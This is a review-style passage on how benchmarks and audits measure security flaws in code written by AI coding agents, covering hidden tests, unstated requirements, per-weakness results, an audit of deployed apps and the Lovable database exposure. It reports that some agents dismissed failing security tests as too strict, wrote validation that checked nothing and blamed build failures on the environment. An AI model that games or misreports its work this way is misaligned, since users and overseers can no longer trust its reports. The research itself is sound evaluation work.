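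The surrounding code supports that verdict. Django's login code hashes a password even when the username has no account, which is the only reason an attacker sees a slower reply for usernames that don't exist. An agent that reads this code can tell that the project already tries to hide which usernames exist, and that an early return would defeat that. Claude Fable 5.1 made a similar inference when it put Home Assistant's error log behind the login check. The agents in the main SusVibes experiment were also given a general reminder to avoid common vulnerabilities, and the CWE catalogue has a separate entry for leaks through response times.

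However, the procedure suffers from hindsight. The model that approved the request was shown the repair and only had to find a justification for it, whereas the coding agent had to come up with the precaution itself. Each failed check also led to a broader request, which makes almost any line easier to justify. Django's own developers, who knew the project far better than an agent that has just opened it, had maintained the function without the fake check, so the inference can't have been obvious. Still, people do overlook requirements that they accept as soon as someone points them out, and Django's developers accepted this one.

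The hidden test is a fair standard for the code, because the project's developers want the protection. It is also a demanding but defensible test of the agent, because the codebase contained the clue. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that builds a login page for a new site from a one-sentence request. That agent has no Django login code to learn from beyond what the framework provides, and the site's owner may publish the member list anyway.

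Another SusVibes task requires far less guesswork. In aiohttp-session, a library that websites use to remember their visitors, each session has a creation time and a maximum age. SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a version that read both values but never compared them, so a stolen cookie would keep working for months after it should have expired. The only purpose of a maximum age is to end old sessions, so an evaluator can fail this code without knowing anything about the owner.

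### Opposite rules for unstated requirements

Designers of general programming benchmarks treat unstated requirements as mistakes. SWE-Bench Pro is a widely used benchmark in which agents change real software projects and hidden tests check whether the changes work. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 of its public tasks. They call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes the tests and every other solution fails. In 141 tasks, the main defect was that the tests required something the instruction did not mention. They repaired 119 of these, mostly by adding the missing detail to the instruction, and discarded the other 22.

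One repaired task asks for a list of the applications on a Mac. In the hidden test, the program can't read an application's name and has to derive it from the folder name, `Sample.app`. Two agents reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. No agent had solved this task under the old instruction. After the engineers added the rule about the `.app` ending, all five systems in the comparison solved it.

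Dan and colleagues also checked that the repaired instructions were sufficient. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from those instructions alone. They kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

Their definition, read literally, makes every LSCBench task invalid, because the vulnerable code satisfies the description and fails the tests. Adding the missing requirement to the descriptions would make the tasks valid but defeat their purpose, which is to test whether an agent protects users without being told to.

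A security benchmark can leave out default requirements and still meet the criterion used by the auditors of SWE-Bench Pro, who flagged a task when the tests rejected a patch "consistent with a reasonable reading of the instruction". Reporting `Sample.app` is consistent with a reasonable reading, but letting a stranger's archive overwrite the application's settings is not, even if the instruction doesn't explicitly forbid it. If the reference fix reflects a choice, such as how long a share link should last, leaving it out is the same defect that Dan and colleagues repaired. The designer then has to include the policy in the request or give the agent a codebase from which it can work the policy out.

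Security researchers could also borrow the blind check by giving the request to several security engineers who have not seen the repair and asking which protections they would include. If most of them name the protection that the hidden test checks, the request probably implies it. Neither SusVibes nor LSCBench included this step. The LSCBench experts had the repair at hand when they reviewed the descriptions, so their approval has the same hindsight problem as the approval of the Django request.

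### Can other models show what a request implies?

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to read the prompts. Its tool, TestJack, audits solutions that have already passed a benchmark's tests. One model compares a solution with the prompt, writes new tests for requirements that the solution may have missed, and keeps only tests that the reference solution passes. A second model rejects tests of behaviour that the prompt doesn't require.

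If a solution fails a new test and the prompt contains the requirement, the solution is at fault. If the requirement is only implied, TestJack looks at how other models handled the same task. For a requirement *q*:

ρ(*q*) = (models that skip *q*) / (models with at least one passing solution)

A model skips *q* if most of its passing solutions fail the new test. Counting models instead of solutions keeps a model with many attempts from dominating the result. If at most half of the models skip *q* (ρ(*q*) ≤ 1/2), Yao and colleagues conclude that a reader can infer the requirement, and they fail the solutions that don't meet it. If more than half skip it, they attribute the failures to the prompt.

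For example, in one prompt, output must go to a destination such as `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`, where a colon separates the format from the file name. The prompt doesn't specify what should happen if the file name also contains a colon. Many solutions can't handle that case, and Yao and colleagues present this as a fault in the prompt. The audit is strict overall and rejected 1,545 of 4,487 solutions that had passed their benchmarks' own tests.

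The majority rule makes sense for file names with colons, but it works poorly for security, because many models can overlook the same requirement. People can also overlook it, as in the password-storage experiments, where most freelancers who received no security instruction stored the passwords insecurely. By the majority rule, the client's description would be at fault, even though secure storage is a default requirement.

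Under TestJack's rule, the insecure code on at least 194 of LSCBench's 450 tasks would be attributed to the prompt rather than the models. On 252 tasks, none of the six models produced a solution that was both working and secure. Their functional pass rates imply about 353 functional failures in total, so all six can have failed functionally on at most 58 tasks. On the other 194 or more, at least one model wrote working code, and all of the working code was insecure. Some of the security requirements on these tasks may be impossible to infer from the prompt, but the rule can't separate them from protections that every model tends to omit. Protection against log injection, which every model family failed to provide on CWEval, may be one of these.

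Yao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. An agent may recognise an unstated requirement and skip it anyway, because training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for untested behaviour. Many agent programs also instruct the model to make as few changes as possible. Different models may also misread the prompt in the same way.

The rule is more useful when most models add a protection without being asked. A reader can then evidently infer the protection from the request, so leaving it out is hard to excuse. The evaluator learns little about the request when most models omit the protection.

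Testing what the models know is another way to investigate a shared omission. In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey with experiments on AI and secure code, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) turned 456 secure-coding rules into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The questions cover what a rule requires, why breaking it is dangerous, how to follow it and when it applies. All four models averaged at least 86% on each of the three sets of rules. But across the models and prompting methods in the study, the joint pass rate of their code was on average 48 points below the knowledge score on CWEval and 73 points below it on BaxBench.

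A quiz score and a pass rate measure different things, so the size of that gap has no exact meaning. The models, including Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, were also small or are now dated. Still, the results make it unlikely that models leave out protections mainly because they never learned the rules. They may instead fail to recall a rule when it is needed. A quiz question mentions the rule, but a request for a document-sharing site doesn't. Secure-coding quizzes can therefore show that a model has the relevant knowledge, but not that a particular request should have led the model to recall it.

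### Errors in the tests

A hidden test can also be wrong about a requirement that the request does imply. For SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues asked five software engineering experts to review the security tests of the 200 tasks that had passed the automatic checks.

| Reviewers' finding | Share of security tests |
|---|---|
| Accepts alternative secure solutions | 49.5% |
| Checks the right property but may reject some unusual secure solutions | 44.0% |
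| Depends on how the original developers wrote the repair | 6.5% |

The experts then revised the tests in the last two groups, and 186 tasks remained after a second round of checks. Endor Labs' ranking uses the earlier version of the benchmark, so some of the failures it reports may come from tests that the SusVibes reviewers later corrected.

The name of Django's own test, `test_make_password_calls`, suggests that it checks for calls to the hashing function and doesn't measure response times. If so, an agent that equalised the times by another method would fail the test despite having fixed the timing leak.

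The tests that Wu and colleagues inherited had the opposite fault. Most LSCBench vulnerabilities come from CVE-Factory, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities with tests. Many of these tests searched the source code for certain text instead of running an attack, so a solution could sometimes pass by adding the right comments. The experts rewrote both the functional and the security tests for every vulnerability they selected from the collection.

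Looking for a particular defence is an unreliable way to judge whether code is secure, even when the evaluator reads the code carefully. Patir and colleagues used language models to judge whether each working program contained one of the expected defences against an attack, then compared the verdicts with the results of real attack tests. In 1,100 cases, the program resisted the attack without an expected defence. One such program checked that a file's final path stayed inside the destination folder, a sound repair that wasn't on the list. In 287 cases, the program seemed to contain the right defence but was still vulnerable. For example, a program meant to prevent HTTP response splitting checked that the header value was valid UTF-8 text, but line breaks are valid UTF-8, so the attack still worked. The counts are approximate because the models that judged the defences also make mistakes,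 but looking for expected defences clearly produces errors in both directions.

Farinha also found faults in DualGauge and BaxBench. DualGauge uses a language model to judge its test results, and it contains the two tasks where the model passed code that had never run. In another DualGauge task, a security test checked that a Fibonacci function would refuse an enormous number. One version kept calculating until the system stopped it after 60 seconds, and the judge passed it. BaxBench runs real attacks and had no false passes of this kind, but the security tests for two of its scenarios always end without a result, so it can never report a secure application for them.

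BaxBench's functional tests penalise stricter code by using the short password `pass1`, an 11-character application secret and card numbers that fail the standard checksum. Farinha reran one set of 28 BaxBench applications with values that follow published standards. The number of working, secure applications rose from 16 to 20 for code written with a list of security requirements and stayed at 17 for code written without the list. Changing a handful of arbitrary test values was enough to reverse the comparison, so the original values had hidden an advantage of the stricter code. Farinha chose the new values after seeing the results, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution.

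Errors like these could change the ranking of agents with close scores. They are much less likely to explain why more than half of the working solutions fail on both SusVibes and LSCBench, because experts revised the tests for LSCBench and the published version of SusVibes before the main experiments.

### Why the rates do not describe ordinary work

Nearly all of these tasks exist because a developer once made a security mistake. Wu and colleagues ranked the public vulnerabilities by difficulty, based on how many files and lines the repair changed and the size of the project. They then took the hardest in each language while making sure every type of weakness was represented.

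This is a sensible way to find out what agents do when a request contains a trap, but it doesn't show how often requests contain one. Let *s* be the share of ordinary requests with a trap of this kind. Let *v* be the conditional vulnerability rate on those requests, and *u* the rate on all others, with both kinds of request equally likely to end in working code. Then:

overall rate = *s* × *v* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

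The benchmarks estimate *v*, which was 57% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the SusVibes tasks. If the agent introduced no other vulnerabilities, about 3% of its working solutions would be vulnerable if 5% of requests contained such a trap, and about 23% if 40% did. None of the benchmarks estimates *s*. They also provide little evidence about *u*, because their security tests mostly look for one known flaw per task.

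Studies of more ordinary programming tasks report far fewer vulnerabilities. SWE-bench, the predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro, consists of issues that people reported on GitHub, whether or not they concerned security. Nong and colleagues cite a study that found vulnerabilities in 4.3% to 6.0% of agents' functionally correct patches when no attacker was involved. When an attacker added a malicious suggestion to the issue description, the share rose to 40.7%.

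*How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) examined patches for SWE-bench issues with several static analysers and counted a finding only if a majority of them agreed. The analysers raised 1,383 alerts for the agent program OpenHands, but the final count was 44 vulnerabilities in the patches for 11 issues. Three issues accounted for 35 of the 44, so an average over all patches would not show how concentrated the vulnerabilities were. OpenHands's patch for one of those three issues was more than 500,000 lines long.

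*Evaluating Software Development Agents* (2024) found no vulnerabilities in the agents' patches for GitHub issues, in the project maintainers' patches, or in the same files before they were patched. This may mean that the code was safe, or that the method missed flaws, as CodeQL did in the comparison by Dai and colleagues.

The low and high figures are compatible. If agents failed on 70% of the requests that contain a trap and on no others, an overall rate of 4.3% to 6.0% would mean that about 6% to 9% of requests contain one. This is only an illustration, because the studies used different agents and oracles. Memorised code may also have distorted some of the results.

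The lower figures don't describe vibe coding either, because Deng and colleagues' objection to benchmarks in established codebases also applies to these patches. A trap may be much more common in a request for a new document-sharing site than in a bug report.

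## Do the failures come from unstated policies or from careless coding?

An agent can fail a hidden security test because it had no way to know the rule, or because it wrote code that no owner would accept. The owner can fix the first problem by supplying the rule, but the second requires a better agent. The LSCBench results for each type of weakness and an audit of 200 deployed applications contain clear examples of both. Careless coding seems to explain more of the failures than the researchers' own labels suggest.

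### LSCBench by type of weakness

Wu and colleagues sorted LSCBench's 150 vulnerabilities into eight families by what the protection has to do. The table pools results from all six models.

| Family | Example of a flaw | Vulnerabilities | Joint pass rate | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Reading past the end of an array | 24 | 34.3% | 56% |
| Path and file handling | Writing an archive entry outside its folder | 24 | 24.3% | 73% |
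| Injection | Running a user's text as a command | 40 | 23.9% | 72% |
| Deserialization | Letting uploaded data create any program object | 7 | 19.0% | 80% |
| Access control | Opening another member's document | 24 | 18.3% | 80% |
| Input validation | Accepting a malformed request | 16 | 14.6% | 83% |
| Server-side request forgery | Fetching an internal address for a user | 7 | 2.4% | 97% |
| Information exposure | Printing a password in a report | 8 | 0.7% | 99% |

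The joint pass rate, weighted by the number of vulnerabilities, is about 26% for the first four families and about 13% for the last four. These averages are calculated from the table and do not appear in the paper.

Wu and colleagues explain the order by distinguishing defences that a good agent includes unasked from policies that cannot be inferred from the code. In the families at the bottom, the missing policy covers things such as who may act, which data to withhold and which addresses to refuse. They conclude that agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well, without reasoning about how people will use or attack it.

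One case fits this explanation closely. Qwen3.8-Max had to fill in part of libheif, a library for reading image files. The missing code follows references from one image to another, and the description did not specify what should happen if an image has no references. The agent never discussed malformed files, but it wrote a loop that stops when the list of references is empty, which was all the protection the code needed. Five of the six models included some form of this check. The sixth, GPT-5.6 Sol, took the first entry without checking that there was one, as the original vulnerable code had done, and its program crashed on every malformed image.

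### A failure that needed no policy

Kimi-K3's YAML importer, which passed every functional test and failed every security test, is a clear case of careless coding. The task description required the program to read each file in an archive "as YAML into a mapping" (a set of names and values), but the agent could choose how. Kimi-K3 used the library's default loader, although the safe loader would have read ordinary settings files just as well.

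The four security tests uploaded archives containing text that named program objects, which the default loader would then create. Three of the tests made the server create a file, and the fourth made it contact an outside address. No reasonable owner of a settings importer wants an uploaded file to do either, so the agent didn't need to know more about the owner to see that it should prevent both.

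None of the 33 checks in the agent's own test used a malicious file. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also used the default loader, although DeepSeek's code didn't compile because it called a nonexistent method.

Another task had the agents rebuild a service that runs the operating system's `mount` command with user-stored paths. All six models got the same description, which didn't mention injection. Four passed the paths as separate arguments, and Claude Fable 5 explained unprompted that this way "stored fields cannot inject commands". Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 inserted the paths into a shell command string, so a path containing a semicolon could start a second command.

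### Do the lowest scores reflect unstated policies?

The ranking of the families is uncertain because a few unusual projects could have produced the lowest scores. Information exposure had one success in 144 attempts and request forgery had three in 126, but those attempts covered only eight and seven vulnerabilities respectively, each attempted 18 times.

Access control and deserialization have nearly the same joint pass rates, 18.3% and 19.0%, even though the owner usually decides which users may open a document, while the YAML flaw is wrong under any policy. Among working solutions, access control does slightly better. Individual weaknesses fit the unstated-policy explanation even less well. The models prevented SQL injection in 19.4% of attempts, and prevented users from reaching other people's records by changing an identifier in 19.8%. They prevented code injection, where the program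 runs a user's text as code, in only 4.9%, although hardly any owner would want to allow it.

The access control family also includes four vulnerabilities to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended. The joint pass rate for these four was 8.3%. Almost any site with logins should prevent this by default, so the family's low score doesn't come only from missing policies.

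Programming language also complicates the comparison, because the types of weakness are unevenly spread across languages. Of the 24 memory-safety vulnerabilities, 21 are in C or C++, while request forgery is mostly in Java. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the difference between languages to the weaknesses in each language's tasks. That can't explain the difference between Python and PHP. If every vulnerability had its family's average score, the joint pass rate would be about 19% for Python and 20% for PHP, but the actual rates were 30% and 10%.

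Leaving out memory safety and the two smallest families at the bottom is a rough way to limit these problems. The two groups' joint pass rates then change from 26% and 13% to about 24% and 17%. The remaining difference is modest and could have other causes.

Wu and colleagues' two cases from the lowest families also don't depend much on an owner's choice. In one, the agents restored part of the settings code of syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. One setting is the password for a signing key. All six models formatted it like the neighbouring settings, so syft printed the password in its reports, which users publish. Claude Fable 5 checked that the setting appeared in the report and described this as correct. Wu and colleagues write that no line of the code shows what the value is or where it will end up. But the field is called "password", and according to the task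 description, the section appears in the reports.

The other case is LocalAI, a program that serves AI models to users and lets them install a model by giving its address. The agents had to write the function that fetches the file at that address. If the address pointed to a file on the server itself, the code from all six tested models read it, whatever folder it was in. In the tests, this exposed the system's list of accounts and the server's environment variables, where programs often keep secrets. The original developers had allowed reads only from the models folder. The owner can decide whether to allow a second folder, but nobody who serves models to strangers would want to give them the account list or the environment variables.

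Agents can therefore sometimes infer a requirement that the request doesn't state. Wu and colleagues may still be right that agents rarely consider how people will use the finished program, especially since a general security reminder barely helped with information exposure and request forgery. In the longitudinal study on CWEval, however, protection against request forgery improved in every model family, while protection against log injection, which needs only a small local fix, did not.

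Unstated policies could not account for most of the failures. In 1,773 of the 2,700 attempts, the code worked but was insecure, and about 57% of those attempts involved the first four families, where the protection rarely depends on the owner. Even if unstated policies explained every failure in the other four families, they would account for only about 43% of the total. The 57% partly reflects the choice of tasks, since 95 of the 150 vulnerabilities belong to the first four families.

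### Causes found in 120 failed attempts

Security experts on Wu's team examined 20 failed attempts by each model to find the cause. The team describes a typical pattern for each model but doesn't report how often each cause occurred.

Kimi-K3 treated the functional description as complete and left out anything not in it. When its own tests revealed a security problem, its response was sometimes that "the test is too strict". GLM-5.3 tended to allow access when the description was ambiguous and wrote checks that the program never called. DeepSeek-V4-Pro included validation that didn't actually check anything and attributed failed builds to the environment. Qwen3.8-Max mostly failed because its programs hung or ran far too slowly.

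Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often failed because they reproduced the public project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 did this most often, and it also lost some attempts because Anthropic's safety filter blocked the task.

Copying from memory is a third cause of failure, separate from missing policies and ordinary carelessness, and it may be partly an effect of the benchmark. An agent that rebuilds a well-known project may remember the original's vulnerable code. That original isn't there to copy when a person asks for a new document-sharing site, though the agent may still reproduce common insecure patterns.

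### An audit of 200 deployed applications

Deng and colleagues looked for flaws in applications that people had built with agents and put online. Such applications aren't labeled as agent-built, so the researchers searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and of Lovable, a service that builds websites from conversations, and found 74,800 projects. They removed projects that were too small, too large or poorly documented. They then kept only those in which an agent had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines of code. They counted a commit as an agent's work if it carried the agent's signature.

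That left 9,041 applications, 96% of them web applications. The researchers drew 200 at random from the 984 web applications that were still online. The selection shows that agents wrote almost all the code. The narrower meaning of vibe coding also requires that nobody reviewed the code, which the selection doesn't show. The pace suggests there was little review, since the median project in the full collection had 8,254 lines of code and took about eight days from first to last commit.

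Four AI auditors, made by combining two coding agents with two sets of security instructions, examined each of the 200 applications. The researchers then narrowed down the findings in steps:

| Step | Findings left |
|---|---|
| Reports from the four auditors | 11,150 |
| After merging duplicates and removing flaws that an agent had not introduced | 2,125 |
| After another agent traced each flaw through the code and tried a harmless attack on the live site | 1,287 |
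| After two researchers independently judged each flaw exploitable | 1,186 |

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median among those was six. Two outside researchers audited 20 of the projects for missed flaws, without seeing the results, and found nothing new.

The 91.0% is the share of applications with at least one flaw, so it can't be compared with a benchmark's conditional vulnerability rate for single tasks. An application with a hundred functions has many chances to fail. Audited projects with more than 20,000 lines averaged 12.4 vulnerabilities, compared with 2.1 for those with up to 5,000 lines.

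Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 flaws (28.6%) in 64% of the applications, followed by injection with 199 and login failures with 176. The ranking depends on what researchers count. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026), 48 of 75 confirmed findings were misconfigurations and only 11 were access-control flaws. But the misconfiguration count was inflated by how the researchers packaged the applications for testing, for example by running every application with full administrator rights.

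### Eight ways an agent introduced a flaw

Two members of Deng's team read the code, surrounding comments and change history for each vulnerability, and described how the flaw had arisen. They arrived at eight failure modes.

| Failure mode | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | 658 (55.5%) | A page displays outside text without escaping it |
| Demo-oriented design | 174 (14.7%) | Login tokens sit in the browser in an easily reversed encoding, "for demo" |
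| Incomplete change propagation | 110 (9.3%) | A new key check protects new functions but not 11 older ones |
| Function-fix side effects | 100 (8.4%) | A second login with a fixed password gets around a login error |
| User-dependent security | 72 (6.1%) | The user publishes backups that the agent expected the user to exclude |
| Forgotten obligations | 50 (4.2%) | A note says to add the password check later, and nobody does |
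| Hallucination | 13 (1.1%) | The code calls an encryption function that doesn't exist |
| Insecure instructions | 9 (0.8%) | The project's instructions ask for a secret key to be hidden with a Caesar cipher |

Several modes are plainly unfinished work. A note to add the password check, or a call to a non-existent encryption function, shows that the agent knew about the requirement. Forgotten obligations, incomplete propagation, function-fix side effects and hallucination together account for 273 flaws, or 23%. In most of these, the project contains some sign that somebody intended a protection. When Deng and colleagues replayed a sample of the tasks, agents sometimes wrote down the risk and still produced the flawed code.

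"Hidden security rules" is harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues define such a rule as a requirement that is necessary for safe code but not explicit in the user's request. Their examples include hashing passwords, checking input before using it and enforcing security checks on the server, where a visitor can't bypass them. The example in the table is also a default requirement, because no reasonable owner wants a stranger's text to run as code on the page. Escaping prevents this by marking characters so that the browser displays them as text.

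But the category also contains many access-control flaws. "Check permissions on the server" is a default requirement, while "only managers may see the expenses" is the owner's decision, and an agent can violate either one when the request doesn't mention it. The published results don't separate the 658 flaws into these two kinds, so the 55.5% can't serve as an estimate of how often agents lacked a policy. As a rough indication, even if all 339 access-control flaws depended on the owner's choice, 71% of the vulnerabilities would remain, and many of the remaining ones involve default requirements such as preventing injection.

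Another problem is that a GitHub project usually doesn't include the conversation that produced the code. Deng and colleagues explain that they could identify an insecure instruction only if it survived in the project's files or comments, which keeps their count of such instructions low. Unstated rules are also hard to identify. If a user asked for a check and the agent ignored the request, the finished code could look exactly like code from a user who never mentioned it. The figures of 55.5% and 0.8% therefore don't show how often users ask for something insecure.

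### How did the auditors know that an access was unauthorised?

The audit's procedure establishes that an attack works. That is nearly enough to show an injection vulnerability, but showing an access-control vulnerability also requires knowing that the owner didn't want to allow the access, and no step involves asking the owner. The two reviewers' close agreement shows that they shared a view of what is acceptable, but it doesn't show that the owners would share it.

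In some cases there was little need to ask what the policy was. One audited site, a healthcare provider's, exposed a large amount of customer information. Other cases depend on the application, as with the expenses page. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that returns an invoice to any logged-in user who supplies its number, which is a serious flaw unless the company treats invoices as shared documents.

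*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) notes that web applications seldom come with a written access-control policy, so detection tools have to infer one. *A Survey of Prevent and Detect Access Control Vulnerabilities* (2023) describes some older tools that use the checks already in the code as evidence of what the developers intended, and others that monitor ordinary use and treat all observed behavior as allowed.

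ABSENTIA, the tool by Duarte and colleagues, uses language models for this. It first lists every address where the application accepts requests. An agent then reads the code behind each one, writes down what that code should guarantee, and tries to construct a request that breaks the guarantee. In a test on 30 published access-control vulnerabilities in real applications, ABSENTIA found 19, an agent using the same model without this procedure found three, and the static analysers CodeQL and Semgrep found none.

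The code therefore contains a good deal of evidence about the intended policy, but that evidence is sometimes misleading. A security researcher who reviewed a sample of ABSENTIA's access-control reports found only 42% of them valid.

Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, tried to reduce such errors with a tool called FLINT. It uses a language model to list the data each function touches and the checks that seem to protect it, then a conventional program to verify those checks. The researchers used FLINT to find 112 vulnerabilities and demonstrated each with a working attack. But on five whole applications, 9 of FLINT's 24 highest-confidence findings were not flaws. In five of those nine, the application allowed the access by design.

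For one of the real flaws, other functions in the code gave good evidence of a policy. In an add-on for the workplace chat program Mattermost, the functions for editing and deleting a comment checked that the user owned it, but the function for restoring a deleted comment didn't. This difference suggested that the developers had forgotten a check, and Mattermost confirmed the report.

Yang's and Duarte's teams studied established applications, where such contrasts reflect what human developers wanted. In a vibe-coded application, they may only reflect what the agent happened to do. In Deng and colleagues' example, new functions have a key check but 11 older ones don't. This resembles the Mattermost flaw and is probably a flaw too, but the owner might have wanted the older functions to stay open. If an agent leaves out every ownership check, an auditor has no contrast to notice.

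Other parts of the application can give clues about an unstated policy. A database that records an owner for every invoice suggests that ownership matters, and so does a page that shows users only their own invoices. Such clues can justify reporting the access to the application's owner, but they don't always justify counting it as a vulnerability before the owner has answered.

### Exposed databases on sites built with Lovable

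A vulnerability in sites built with Lovable shows how default and application-specific requirements mix in practice. These sites often have no server program, so the visitor's browser sends requests directly to a database, using a key that anyone can read. The only protection is row-level security, database rules that determine which rows each visitor may read or change. If the rules are missing or too loose, a visitor can edit a request to get the whole table.

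Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, describes finding the vulnerability in March 2025 on Linkable, a site that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages. By changing one request, Palmer obtained the email addresses of about 500 users. Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script that visited the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase, recorded each page's requests to outside services, and changed those requests to retrieve all the available data. The script found 303 exposed endpoints in 170 projects, or 10.3% of those visited. Palmer worked at Replit, which competes with Lovable, but the method is simple enough to check.

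The script tested whether the data came back but not whether the owner had meant to publish it. Some data should be public, such as a shop's list of products. Palmer's technical advisory, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), tells owners to write explicit rules that let everyone read non-sensitive public data. Some of the 170 projects may therefore have exposed only what their owners meant to publish. Projects that the script didn't flag may have had flaws behind a login, which it didn't test.

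Much of what Palmer found needs no such caution, because no reasonable owner would accept it. The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and the owners' keys for paid services. On Linkable, Palmer could also add a record marked "paid" without paying.

In April 2025, Lovable introduced a security scanner. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had any access rule, not whether the rule was right. A rule that lets everybody read every row would pass. To check whether a rule is right, a scanner would need information about who is supposed to see the data, and in many cases nobody had written that down.

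Lovable disputes the vulnerability because, according to the official record, NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. In April 2026 the dispute was still on record, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the entry in a Spanish catalogue, listed the severity as 9.3 out of 10.

Lovable has a point, since only the customer knows which tables should be public. But a platform can refuse access until somebody allows it. An owner will soon notice if the product list doesn't appear on the page, but may never notice that strangers can read the customer list, especially if, as Palmer suspects, many of Lovable's users don't understand row-level security.

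Lovable later had trouble with an unclear policy of its own, according to The Stack's *Lovable spews user data, says chats were meant to be publicly accessible*. Marking a project as "public" also let other people read the conversation in which the user had built it, but many users thought the word applied only to the finished application. Lovable called that a reasonable reading, and by December 2025 it had made projects and conversations private by default. In February 2026, a change to its permissions system accidentally made the conversations of public projects readable by others again. A test that tried to open one would have given the same result before the policy change, when access was allowed, and after the February error, when it was a breach.

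## Does adding security requirements to the request change the result?

A finished application rarely shows whether the agent lacked a requirement or ignored one. Researchers can tell which happened by giving agents the same task in different words and comparing the results. Naiakshina and her colleagues did this with freelancers in the password-storage experiments. In similar experiments with coding agents, adding one sentence to the request raised the joint pass rate by 1 to 21 percentage points, and a longer, more technical request made a vulnerability much more likely.

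### Reading the outcomes

If an agent writes the flawed archive importer from a request that doesn't mention security, an evaluator can rerun the task with a general reminder ("make sure the code is secure") or a named requirement ("no archive entry may write outside the user's folder").

- If the general reminder is enough, the agent could infer the requirement but gave it low priority.
- If only the named requirement helps, the agent was missing information.
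- If neither helps, the agent lacks the skill.

"Missing information" can mean two things, though. A request that leaves out the rule that only managers may see the expenses is incomplete, because that rule depends on the owner and no agent can work it out. But every reasonable owner wants archives to stay inside their folder, so the request already implies this, and a better agent would not need the reminder.

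### One added sentence

Wu and colleagues reran four models on all 450 LSCBench tasks, adding a sentence to the request that asked for code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The conditional rates in the table are calculated from their pass rates.

| Model | Joint pass rate without reminder | Joint pass rate with reminder | Conditional vulnerability rate without | Conditional vulnerability rate with |
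|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | 72.3% | 47.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | 75.5% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | 75.4% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | 75.5% | 72.9% |

Functional pass rates moved by about three points at most, so the first three models did not gain security by leaving features out. The sentence doesn't name any protections, so the models must have been able to infer many requirements that they had left out before.

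GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 208 tasks securely with the reminder, while the six models in the main experiment had solved 198 between them without it. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore solved at least ten tasks that no model had previously solved securely, even though the reminder gave no new information about the flaw. This is further evidence against TestJack's rule of blaming the prompt when most models miss a requirement.

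DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly improved when given the same one-sentence security reminder. Experts who audited its failures had found validation code that didn't check anything, which suggests that the agent lacked skill. So whether a reminder is enough depends on the agent as well as the request.

The effect also varied by type of weakness. For the three models that improved, joint pass rates reached about 50% on deserialization, path handling and memory safety, compared with averages of 19%, 24% and 34% across all six models in the main runs. Rates for information exposure and server-side request forgery remained among the lowest.

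Wu and colleagues conclude that a reminder doesn't make agents consider which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse. They also suggest that the models still lack secure-coding knowledge, but the experiment can't establish that, because none of its runs included a named requirement. For example, the tool syft printed a signing password in its reports. Leaving out that field takes almost no skill, and an agent might well do it if the request said "never print passwords in the report". The agent's failure would then be not recognising that a familiar rule applied.

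BaxBench has results for all three kinds of prompt. The general version asks the model to follow security best practices. The most specific version warns of every weakness that the tests check. BaxBench calls this version unrealistic because a real requester could rarely anticipate them all. The last column is derived from the leaderboard figures that Farinha gives for Claude Opus 4.5 as of October 2026.

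| Prompt | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 86.2% | 56.1% | 35% |
| General reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 22% |
| Tested weaknesses named | 80.9% | 68.6% | 15% |

The general reminder raised the joint pass rate by ten points, and naming the weaknesses added only 2.5 more. The conditional rate shows a larger benefit from naming them, but less of the code worked. About 15% of the working code was still insecure after the model was warned about each tested weakness, which suggests that the model lacked the skill for those tasks or that their tests had errors.

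*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* reports a difference in the same direction on a much smaller scale. It compared ordinary prompts with security-focused versions across six applications. The ordinary prompts led to 51 findings and the security-focused ones to 24. Six applications are too few for a precise estimate, and fewer findings don't show that the applications still did everything requested.

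### Baselines that already mention security

SusVibes seems to contradict these results. Zhao and colleagues gave SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 more specific guidance in two ways, and neither helped much.

| Guidance | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Agent picks likely weaknesses first | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71% |
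| Target weakness named | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |

The baseline in the first row, the paper's headline result, already included a general security reminder, and Zhao and colleagues report no run without one. Their experiment therefore measures what specific guidance adds to a general reminder. The gain was 3.3 points, close to the 2.5 points on BaxBench. The large gains on LSCBench came from adding a general reminder to requests that had none.

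The 3.3-point difference also amounts to only six tasks out of 186 (28 against 22), each attempted once, so chance could account for much of it.

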